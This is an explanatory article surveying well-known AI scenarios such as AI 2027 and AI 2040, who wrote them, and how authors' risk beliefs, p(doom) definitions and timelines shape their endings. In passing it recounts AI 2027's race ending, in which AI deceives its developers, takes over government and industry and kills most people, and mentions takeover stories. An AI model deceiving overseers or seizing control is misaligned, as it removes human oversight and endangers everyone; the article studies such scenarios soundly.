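# Who writes AI scenarios, and how authors' views of risk shape the endings

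## What an AI scenario is and what its ending claims

An AI scenario is a step-by-step written account of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might develop and affect the world. Its authors may want to forecast, warn, help a government prepare or argue for a policy. The ending is the state of the world when the account stops, such as human extinction, permanent loss of control to machines, rule by a few people or broad prosperity. The ending sometimes, but not always, reflects where the author thinks AI is heading.

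*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a race between an American and a Chinese AI developer and has two endings. In the "race" ending, the American company presses on despite signs that its AI is deceiving it. The systems gain control of government and industry, and in mid-2030 they release biological weapons that kill most people within hours, then use drones to kill the survivors. In the "slowdown" ending, a committee votes six to four to slow down, researchers build a safer system, and prosperity follows. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. Four of its six authors had worked on the earlier scenario. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, the world holds back superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task) until 2040, and humanity flourishes.

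The team was no more optimistic when it published AI 2040 than when it published AI 2027. Thomas Larsen, an author of both scenarios, described the present course in Axios' *First look* (2026) as a "really scary status quo", and the introduction to AI 2040 warns that the race between AI companies could easily kill everyone. But the two scenarios make different kinds of claim. The team offered AI 2027 as its "best guess" and said it was not a recommendation, whereas AI 2040 is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". Scott Alexander, the blogger who had rewritten AI 2027 in a livelier style, called the new scenario "a wish list" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

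### Scenarios, forecasts, policy papers and novels

*Imagination*, a textbook chapter on foresight methods, defines a scenario as a systematic account of a possible future state of affairs and of the paths that lead to it. A bare forecast leaves out the paths. For example, in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead gives a 60% chance that by January 2030 there will be an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. The forecast doesn't describe the events leading up to such an AI, but anyone can check in January 2030 whether one exists.

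A scenario contains far more detail, and each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a story depends on ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Eli Lifland, another author of both scenarios, accepted this trade-off in AXRP's episode 50 (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast. The team tried to get the large points right (the rough date, whether the AI turns against its makers, how far the government steps in) and then filled in details it knew were unlikely. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals that the AI systems end up with in the story.

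A scenario that picks the most likely outcome at every step can still be unlikely as a whole. Lifland gives the example of a wild event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. In each month it most likely won't happen, but the chance that it doesn't happen in five years is only about 16%. A story made entirely of the most likely months would therefore be misleadingly calm, and Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably erred in that direction. Because it is hard to judge a whole scenario right or wrong, the team compares speeds instead. In August 2026, it estimated that real progress was running at about 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027.

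A policy paper can argue for a measure without working through a plausible sequence of events that might follow its adoption. The AI Futures Project calls this exercise "scenario scrutiny" and holds that most AI policy proposals fail it, because difficulties and side effects appear once someone tries to write out in detail how the proposal succeeds. This argument has some merit, but an author who chooses the events can also choose ones that favor the proposal.

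An AI scenario can be hard to distinguish from fiction. For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) collected scenarios about AI and the news in a survey of 119 people. They asked for a setting, characters and a plot, as in a short story, but also asked that the result be believable and plausible, which fiction need not be. According to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has dismissed the darker scenarios of Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, as speculative fiction. Fiction can still anticipate real developments. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, point out that novelists explored cyberspace and the attention economy before either existed.

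### Three kinds of scenario

*Scenario types and techniques*, a 2006 futures studies paper by Lena Börjeson and colleagues, sorts scenarios by what the user needs to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how someone can reach a chosen target. These types are usually called predictive, explorative and normative. For AI scenarios, we can use the plainer names best-guess, exploratory and recommendation.

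In a best-guess scenario, the author claims that events will probably go roughly as described, so the broad shape of the ending is fair evidence of what the author believes. AI 2027 has two endings, and Lifland told AXRP that the team thought the race ending more likely than the slowdown ending, which it wrote partly to work out what success would look like. The slowdown ending therefore answers a "what if" question. In Börjeson's scheme, as FoAM's guide *scenario methods* describes it, "what if" scenarios and forecasts are the two predictive types.

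Exploratory scenarios come in sets. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote five AI scenarios and placed them along two axes, the speed of AI progress and the degree to which a few developers dominate it. In one of the five, progress plateaus. By including an ending, authors claim only that it could happen and that somebody should be ready for it. If two of the five endings are grim, that doesn't mean the authors put the chance of a grim future at 40%. They may not have assigned chances at all. Authors' beliefs still affect the selection, because they leave out futures they consider absurd, but the endings reveal much less about those beliefs than the ending of a best-guess scenario does.

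A recommendation scenario ends the way its author wants things to end. The author has to believe that the ending is good and that the plan could lead there, but may still think it improbable. The AI Futures Project's launch post for *AI 2040* describes the scenario as what should happen rather than what will, though "plausible enough to aim for". *AI 2040* does not predict that governments will adopt its plan, but it does predict what would follow if they did. It is therefore both a recommendation and a forecast, a clear case of Börjeson and colleagues' point that a single study can contain more than one type of scenario. An author can sincerely recommend a happy ending and still be deeply pessimistic. To use invented numbers, an author who gives the plan a 10% chance of adoption, and a 70% chance of working once adopted, gives this route to a good ending a 7% chance.

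### What counts as doom

Most of the disputed endings involve misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. An AI takeover happens when such systems gain control that humans cannot take back, whether or not people survive. In the race ending of AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues name December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of steering their own future, but the killing does not start until mid-2030. In between, most diseases become curable, poverty ends and nearly everybody is comfortable. If the story had stopped in 2029, most of its characters would have called the outcome a success, even though it would have been a takeover without extinction.

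This matters for p(doom), the figure that people in the field quote most often about themselves. It is a person's stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity, but there is no agreed definition of the catastrophe and no agreed deadline. Suppose a researcher sees a 30% chance that humanity permanently loses control to AI at some point. She thinks humans die out in a third of those cases, and that 90% of those extinctions would come before 2100. Her p(doom) is 30% if it means any permanent loss of control, and 9% (0.3 × 1/3 × 0.9) if it means extinction by 2100. Two people who shared her views could give these two answers in separate interviews, and one would look like an alarmist compared with the other. Conversely, two people can both say 10% and mean quite different disasters.

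Published figures vary in this way. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a critique of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a p(doom) of 2.6%, counting only misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone. The essay treats the deliberate use of AI to do this as a separate risk with its own probability. Others would add the two, and some would also count permanent rule by a small group of humans. The introduction to AI 2040 sums up AI 2027 as a prediction of "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". That apparently counts the prosperous slowdown ending, in which a small committee controls the superintelligence, as a bad outcome.

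Hidden conditions make a forecast as hard to interpret as loose definitions do. The AI Futures Project writes that if the present race continues, it does not expect humans to keep effective control. Readers can't convert that into a p(doom) without knowing how likely the project thinks the race is to continue.

### Timelines, and the difference between mode and median

In this field, a "timeline" is a person's belief about when AI will reach a specified level of ability. Often that level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, but definitions vary. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. The AI Futures Project uses a stricter definition, which requires AI to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Small changes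 in how the level is worded can move the predicted date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Readers need to check which milestone a forecast refers to, even when comparing forecasts by the same person. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was the end of 2030. That July, in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, his median was the end of 2028 for a different milestone, the full automation of AI research and development.

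Then there is the question of which summary of a belief someone is quoting. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. For AGI the two usually differ, because the distribution is skewed to the right: AGI cannot arrive in the past, but it can arrive very late or never, so the later years form a long tail. An invented forecaster might hold these beliefs:

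| When AGI arrives | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| 2031 | 8% | 65% |
| 2032–2040 | 20% | 85% |
| After 2040, or never | 15% | – |

Her mode is 2027, the year she considers most likely. Her median is 2030, the year in which her cumulative probability passes 50%. She thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027. If she sets a scenario in 2027, readers who take that date as her median will think she expects AGI three years earlier than she does.

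Something similar happened to AI 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from early 2026, gives Kokotajlo's median for AGI at the time of publication as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031; 2027 was the modal year. In the post, the team also complains that several newspapers, including The Guardian and the Daily Mirror, compared the old mode with newer median-based estimates and so misstated how far the team had changed its mind. The complaint is fair, though the team admits that it had not shown its old medians very prominently, and a title with a year in it makes the mistake easy to make.

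An ending, like a date, has to be interpreted before it counts as evidence of what its author believes. This raises the questions of who writes AI scenarios and how much the writer's view of the risk explains the ending. AI 2027 and AI 2040 suggest that belief is not the whole explanation, because their endings differ even though largely the same people wrote both and remained alarmed. The other possible explanations are the scenario's purpose, the interests of the author's employer and the audience the author hopes to reach.

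## Who wrote the best-known AI scenarios

Most of the best-known AI scenarios come from people who have worked in AI safety research or at the companies building AI. The table below lists 19 works from March 2019 to September 2026, and at least 13 of them have an author with that background. The rest come from three think tanks, the British government, an investment research firm and two Princeton computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did.

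### Choosing the sample

There seems to be no published census of AI scenarios and their authors. The table is a hand-picked sample, and the counts below cover only that sample. A work qualified if it was public and in English, described how advanced AI might change society as a whole, and showed some sign that many people, or influential people, had read it. Scenarios published as a set count as one work.

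Readership is hard to check because few authors publish figures. The AI Futures Project reports on its page at Manifund, a charity funding site, that the AI 2027 website has had about a million unique visitors. For most works, the evidence that they are well known is press coverage, citations by later scenario writers, use in government, or the author's position at the head of a large AI company. Including works because of who wrote them biases the sample towards AI laboratories. Two entries only loosely fit the definition of a scenario. *AI as Normal Technology* is mostly argument, and *Machines of Loving Grace* describes benefits by field instead of telling a story year by year. The table includes them because readers treat them as rival pictures of the future.

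Investors and economists took up the form in 2026. That February, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a fictional memo dated June 2028. In the story, according to Fortune (2026), AI has displaced so many office workers that unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the market dip that week may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. James van Geelen, who founded Citrini in 2023, wrote the memo with Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor. In the preface, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces, they call the memo "a scenario, not a prediction" and deny that it is "AI doomer fan-fiction".

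*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by the economists Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), is more conventional. They built a model of the American economy and ran it under modest, substantial and extreme assumptions about AI. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper, and Brown (2026) covered it for Axios in *How AI might reshape the economy*.

Think tanks and governments have mostly published sets of scenarios. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues wrote the five CFG scenarios in *Advanced AI* (2025). Pavel, Ke and colleagues wrote a set for RAND, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, which contains eight scenarios according to the RAND newsletter *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025). In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote up a workshop that the Centre for International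 Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held with the Canadian government. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), by the British Government Office for Science, updates a set that departments across the British government had already used to test policies.

The table omits two works that came out too recently for anyone to judge their reach. *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026), from the Wharton School in late November, is written for business leaders. *World 2030*, from the blog Strange Loop Canon, simulates the American economy in six-month turns in which nine groups, including AI laboratories, banks, workers and the central bank, move at the same time.

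| Scenario and date | Authors | Affiliation then (earlier) | Field | Country | Host or funder | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Failure Looks Like*, March 2019 | Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Computer science | US | AI Alignment Forum | Best guess at how failure would happen |
| *What 2026 Looks Like*, August 2021 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Center on Long-Term Risk (AI Impacts) | Philosophy | UK | LessWrong | Best guess |
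| *The Next Decades Might Be Wild*, December 2022 | Marius Hobbhahn | University of Tübingen | Machine learning | Germany | LessWrong | Best guess |
| *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Own investment firm (OpenAI, FTX Future Fund) | Economics, statistics | US | Own website | Best guess, with recommendations |
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | Dario Amodei | Anthropic (OpenAI, Google) | Physics, biology | US | Own website | Best guess, if people manage the risks |
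| *Gradual Disempowerment*, January 2025 | Jan Kulveit and five others | Mainly universities in Prague, Toronto and Montreal (Future of Humanity Institute, Anthropic) | Machine learning, AI governance | Czechia, Canada, UK | Own website | Exploratory |
| *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, February 2025 | Joshua Clymer | Redwood Research (METR) | Computer science | US | LessWrong | Exploratory |
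| *A History of the Future*, February 2025 | Rudolf Laine | Independent (AI safety research) | Computer science | UK | Own blog, LessWrong | Best guess |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues | AI Futures Project (OpenAI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute) | Philosophy, computer science, psychiatry | US | AI Futures Project | Best guess |
| *AI as Normal Technology*, April 2025 | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor | Princeton University (Kapoor: Facebook) | Computer science | US | Knight First Amendment Institute | Best guess |
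| *The Gentle Singularity*, June 2025 | Sam Altman | OpenAI (Y Combinator) | Technology business | US | Own blog | Best guess |
| *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, July 2025 | Özcan and colleagues | CFG | Foresight, technology policy | Belgium | CFG | Exploratory |
| RAND's eight scenarios, July 2025 | Pavel and colleagues | RAND (Pavel: Atlantic Council, US National Security Council) | National security | US | RAND | Exploratory |
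| The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Soares: Google) | AI alignment theory | US | Commercial publisher | Best guess as to the ending, illustration as to the path |
| *AI National Security Scenarios*, 2026 | Cass-Beggs and da Mota | CIGI (Cass-Beggs: OECD) | Foresight, public policy | Canada | CIGI, Privy Council Office | Exploratory |
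| "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", February 2026 | James van Geelen, Alap Shah | Citrini Research; AI entrepreneur and investor | Finance | US | Citrini Research | Exploratory |
| *AI Scenarios 2030*, June 2026 | Government Office for Science | British government | Foresight | UK | British government | Exploratory |
| *AI 2040*, July 2026 | Larsen, Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Greenblatt, Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project; Greenblatt at Redwood Research | Computer science, mathematics, philosophy | US | Survival and Flourishing Fund, private donors | Recommendation |
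| *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, September 2026 | Korinek and colleagues | Anthropic Institute (Korinek: University of Virginia; Jones: Stanford) | Economics | US | Anthropic | Exploratory |

The country listed is where the organisation is based, whatever the author's nationality. Twelve of the 19 works come from the United States, and the other seven come from Europe or Canada. Few authors label their work as one of the three kinds, so some entries in the last column are judgments.

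### Counting works and counting people

The next table groups the works by where the lead author worked at the time, or by publisher if an institution issued the work. It then counts the named authors in each group, with anyone who wrote several works counted once. The British set came from a government team and adds nobody to the author count.

| Origin | Works (of 19) | Named authors (of 44) |
|---|---|---|
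| AI safety organisations | 5 (26%) | 10 (23%) |
| AI laboratories | 4 (21%) | 8 (18%) |
| Think tanks | 3 (16%) | 13 (30%) |
| Universities | 3 (16%) | 9 (20%) |
| Elsewhere | 4 (21%) | 4 (9%) |

With only 19 works, reclassifying one shifts a category's share by about five percentage points, and several could easily be reclassified. "Elsewhere" includes Aschenbrenner, who had left OpenAI two months before he published, and Laine, an independent writer who had done AI safety research. The university category includes Hobbhahn, who went on to found the safety organisation Apollo Research, and *Gradual Disempowerment*, written mostly by people who work on AI risk. Classifying by current employer therefore understates how many of these works come from people close to the safety field. At least 13 of the 19 (68%) have an author who has at some point worked at an AI laboratory or in AI safety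 research. A generous reading would also count Kapoor's earlier job at Facebook, making it 14.

Think tanks supply more of the named authors than safety organisations do, because they write in teams. But their authors are less visible, and each report contains several futures, so no single ending becomes associated with an author. All three think-tank works in the table are exploratory, as are the British and Anthropic Institute sets. Nine of the ten best-guess works were written by one or two people, and the tenth, AI 2027, came from a small nonprofit organisation.

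Some published lists offer a rough check on the sample. A footnote in the CIGI report gives seven examples of AI scenario studies, three of which are in the table (AI 2027, Clymer's story and the CFG set). The others include studies by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and RAND. That list includes a larger share of institutional work than the table does, as one would expect in a report for national security officials, and it omits the essays by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* is much broader, and includes mainstream entertainment and draft stories by researchers. Starting from either list would give different percentages, but AI 2027 and related scenarios would be hard to leave out of any list of widely read ones.

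### Shared employers

OpenAI is the most common employer in the table. Five authors had worked there by the time they published one of these scenarios: Christiano, Aschenbrenner, Amodei, Kokotajlo and Altman, who runs the company. Between them they wrote or co-wrote seven of the 19 works. Christiano and Amodei wrote safety papers together before Amodei left to co-found Anthropic.

These five have different views of the future. Altman expects a fairly smooth transition to superintelligence, while Kokotajlo left OpenAI, called for more transparency from AI companies and then led the writing of a scenario in which the leading company's AI kills nearly everyone. Working at a frontier laboratory may explain why someone takes very powerful AI seriously and expects it soon, but it can't explain the ending on its own, since people from the same laboratory wrote nearly opposite endings. The people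 who stayed in charge of laboratories wrote more hopefully than those who left, which could reflect their beliefs, their interests or both.

Kokotajlo appears most often, with three works. His job at OpenAI was scenario planning, according to the AI Futures Project's website. In the introduction to AI 2027, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo explains that he meant the 2021 post to run to AGI and beyond, but he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. AI 2027 is in that sense the rest of the earlier work, written with a team.

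That team comes almost entirely from a small group of organisations. Of the seven staff on its website, at least six had worked or held fellowships at OpenAI, at AI safety groups or in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and counts AI risk among its priorities. Thomas Larsen did research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which employs Yudkowsky and Soares. Romeo Dean and Brendan Halstead both held fellowships at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Ryan Greenblatt, who joined the team for AI 2040, works at Redwood Research, where Clymer worked when he wrote his takeover story. Eli Lifland has the most independent credential, a place at or near the top of RAND's forecasting leaderboard, which ranks him against other forecasters.

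The project's funders come from a similar circle. The main ones are a large individual donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose chief backer, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has long funded work on AI risk. In September 2025, five months after AI 2027 appeared, the project announced $1.44 million from the fund and $3.05 million from private donors. That money can't have paid for AI 2027, but it could pay for later work. AI 2040 took most of the team's time for a year, and in the AI Futures Project's launch post Kokotajlo calls such scenarios "megaprojects". One author can write a blog post like *What 2026 Looks Like* in their spare time, but a scenario on the scale of AI 2040 needs donors who think the subject deserves several salaries, and they are more likely to be people who already worry about AI.

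Among the think-tank authors, Cass-Beggs spent more than 25 years in public policy and led strategic foresight at the OECD, and Barry Pavel, lead author of the RAND set, had worked on defence policy at the White House. Their reports also cover severe risks. CIGI's five scenarios include an uncontrollable superintelligence, and the British set includes one in which misaligned systems pose severe risks. The subject of AI takeover has therefore spread well beyond the people who made it famous, though these authors present it as one possibility among several.

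### Reviewers, games and study groups

The authors also read and critique each other's work. Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* for a workshop connected with AI Impacts' Vignettes Project, which asks people to write short stories about AI and then invites comments on anything unrealistic. Hobbhahn cited Kokotajlo's post as an inspiration for his own scenario. At least five of the works in the table were published on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, or on its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. Writers there can expect detailed comments within days, mostly from people who already think advanced AI is coming and could be dangerous.

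AI 2027 drew on a larger group. Kokotajlo and colleagues report feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens on technical questions. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, role-playing games in which players act out an AI crisis. According to the project's Manifund page, 8 to 14 players spend about four hours in roles such as the American president, the Chinese leadership or the head of an AI company, and each tries to act as that person or government really would. At that size, 25 games would have filled between 200 and 350 seats, some of them probably with the same people. Such games can reveal moves the authors had missed. But the players started from a situation the organisers had designed, so the games tested how people might react to an AI crisis much more than whether one was likely.

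The Manifund page also shows how much the reviewers, donors and readers overlap. Austin Chen, who approved the project for the site, was disappointed by an early version of AI 2027, which he thought had "too many cooks in the kitchen", but he praised the final one. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, gave a token donation, although he expects AI to develop substantially more slowly than it does in AI 2027. People in this network disagree about dates and details, but they are much closer to agreeing that the scenario addresses the right questions.

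The CFG set had several links to the same network. The Centre for Future Generations lists *What 2026 Looks Like* among the inspirations for its methods, beside energy scenarios from Shell and the scenarios that climate scientists use. The CFG authors exchanged informal feedback with the AI 2027 team. They also met regularly with researchers from other civil society groups in the AI Scenarios Network, an informal study group whose members criticise each other's drafts. Convergence Analysis, the research institute that founded the group, grew out of a collaboration between David Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The CFG set is still distinct from AI 2027, as its five scenarios include a plateau in AI progress and an independent expert group commented on them.

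The groups also overlap at RAND. Daan Juijn and Bengüsu Özcan, two of the four CFG authors, helped write *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* for RAND (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). The page on RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* mentions hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders and academics, a much larger programme than the AI Futures Project's. When Sarma and colleagues reviewed AGI forecasting for RAND, they thanked both Kokotajlo and Narayanan for feedback, though the two have published opposing pictures of AI's future.

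Government exercises bring in people whom the forums don't reach, but outsiders learn less about these participants. About 30 people attended the Canadian workshop in March 2025, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and company representatives. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) presents the original British set. More than 70 experts contributed to that set, and experts voted to pick the final five scenarios from a shortlist of 13. Such a vote limits how far any one person's fears can shape the result. Government exercises still pick up ideas from individual writers, though. The Canadian report describes its fastest trajectory with a phrase from Amodei's essay, a "country of geniuses in a data centre".

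The economists had their own reviewers. Korinek and colleagues thank 22 people, most of them academic economists, including Daron Acemoglu, who has argued that AI's effect on growth will be modest. They also used Anthropic's model Claude as a research and writing assistant. The Citrini authors seem to have relied mainly on each other. Their sharpest review came after publication, when Citadel Securities, a trading firm, published a rebuttal of the memo arguing that they had misunderstood both economics and how quickly companies adopt technology. According to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*, the memo came from a former analyst at the hedge fund Citadel, which has the same founder as Citadel Securities.

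### How independent are the reviewers?

Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. If they do, a long list of reviewers is less reassuring than it looks, because even a modest correlation between their errors removes most of the benefit of asking many people. If 100 reviewers each estimate the chance of some event, and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the average of their estimates is only as reliable as the average of 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.2), or about five, independent estimates. The 0.2 is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure for the reviewers of AI 2027.

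The AI 2027 team looked for readers who disagreed with it, which is some evidence that scenario writers are not a closed circle. One member wrote in an online discussion that Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of short timelines, had read a draft and liked it, and that Dean Ball, a policy writer closer to those who want AI development to go faster, had too. The AI Futures Project also lists Ball among the people with different views who reacted well.

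Reviewing a scenario does not make someone a co-author or mean that they accept the forecast. Marcus enjoyed a draft but later called Kokotajlo's darker scenarios speculative fiction. Reviewers can correct an implausible step, but the authors decide which comments to accept and how the story ends. In the same discussion, a climate researcher argued that respectable groups in climate science usually get far more outside review before they publish a disaster scenario. The researcher suggested that experts who disagree could publish their comments alongside the scenario. The AI 2027 author liked the idea and said the team might try a version of it.

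## How the writers' beliefs about risk compare with other groups'

Nobody seems to have polled AI scenario writers as a group. The nearest substitute is a poll of leaders in the AI safety community, which many of the writers come from. These leaders are much more worried than other experts. In February 2026, their median estimate of the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses power before 2100 was 25%. Published AI researchers have given medians of 5% to 10% for similar outcomes, and a group of skilled forecasters put extinction by AI at well under 1%. Some of the difference comes from how the questions were worded and who chose to answer, but a large gap remains when people answer the same question.

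### Leaders of the AI safety community

The 25% comes from a survey before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. The published results cover the 59 attendees who let the organisers share their answers. The question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The mean was 34%, well above the median, because nine of the 59 said 70% or more. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

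The question doesn't mention AI. One respondent's probability came mostly from indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still strongly influenced it, even if humans in their present form no longer existed. The 25% therefore covers endings as different as the mass killing in AI 2027 and a comfortable world run by machines.

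The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median attendee thought there was a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. Only 22% gave it even odds by 2030. Several said their dates would have been earlier if the question had covered only desk jobs, because they expected robots to lag behind.

Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to see slightly more risk. The correlation between AGI year and risk was −0.25, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect one in which later dates go with lower risk. Squaring the correlation gives 0.06, so differences in AGI dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With 59 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so there may be no relationship. An author's early date for AGI is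 therefore weak evidence that the author expects a bad outcome.

The organisers also asked where the community should put more effort. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on AI-enabled takeover by humans, such as a permanent dictatorship. On average, respondents slightly favoured less work on takeover by misaligned AI, mainly because of those who expected AGI after 2032. This means they thought takeover by humans was more neglected than takeover by AI, not necessarily more likely.

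When the organisers published the results online, commenters argued about whose views the survey represented. One wrote that the guests were "heavily selected for belief alignment" with one cluster of organisations, which they thought accounted for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The commenter also complained that the organisers had promoted memos arguing for more work on human takeover and then polled the people who had read them. One organiser accepted that an event about existential risk attracts people who worry about it, but thought many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

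Another commenter listed five schools of thought outside that cluster, including academic machine learning, campaigners for a pause, Anthropic and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The survey may therefore underrepresent the institute, the school of Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the bleakest story in the sample of 19 works, or Anthropic, the school of Amodei, who wrote one of the most hopeful. The selection of attendees also affects the survey's timelines. A further commenter pointed out that someone who thinks AGI is a long way off has little reason to become an AI safety leader, and that people who worry mainly about present-day harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend.

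### Published AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which 2,778 people answered. The team randomly assigned respondents different versions of a question about human extinction to see how much the wording affected their answers.

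The version of the question closest to the summit's went to 655 people, who estimated the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" within 100 years. Their median was 5% and their mean 14.4%. Another 1,321 people answered the same question without a deadline, and their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%. A third group of 661 estimated the chance that such a disaster happens because humans cannot control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, so the third median should be no higher than the second. This inconsistency shows that wording can move the median by several points, so it is safer to report these researchers' view as 5% to 10% than as a single number.

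These medians don't show that a sizeable minority is worried. On a separate question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, one in ten respondents gave at least a 25% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. About 2,700 people answered, so roughly 270 published researchers were at least as worried as the median summit attendee. That is several times the number of people who took the summit survey.

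The gap in timelines may be smaller than it looks. The researchers' date for machines that outperform humans at every task, 2047, is 14 years after the summit's median for AGI, but Grace and colleagues combined answers to two versions of the question to get it. Researchers who named a year for a given probability put the even chance 17 years away, or about 2040, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. The summit organisers also asked for a year, so 2040 is the fairer comparison. The researchers were also judging a harder milestone, every task instead of 90% of jobs, and they answered more than two years earlier, when forecasts were changing fast. Their combined date had moved 13 years closer since the 2022 survey.

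Only about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and those who already worried about AI may have been more willing to answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some assumed machines would one day outperform humans at everything. The question about long-run effects does make that assumption, but the three extinction questions refer only to future AI advances. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts answers critics by pointing out that four different questions produced similar answers.

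Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) checked for participation bias in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but the more worried members of each group may still have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts, whose Vignettes Project prompted *What 2026 Looks Like*, is also part of the network that produces AI scenarios.

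People who are interested in AI risk tend to be more worried about it. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports a much larger difference. It used an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, and people who had chosen to attend gave a mean of 50.5% before the event began. Many AI experts, by contrast, have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Studying those ideas may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them, and a single survey can't separate the two effects.

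AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a set of interactive charts about AI futures, gives the median risk in that survey as 10%, double the 2023 figure. It does not specify which question the 10% answers, and one version of the question had already produced 10% in 2023, so the typical researcher's view may have changed less than the doubling suggests.

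Concern among AI researchers may also be growing. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions are too different for the two figures to measure a trend.

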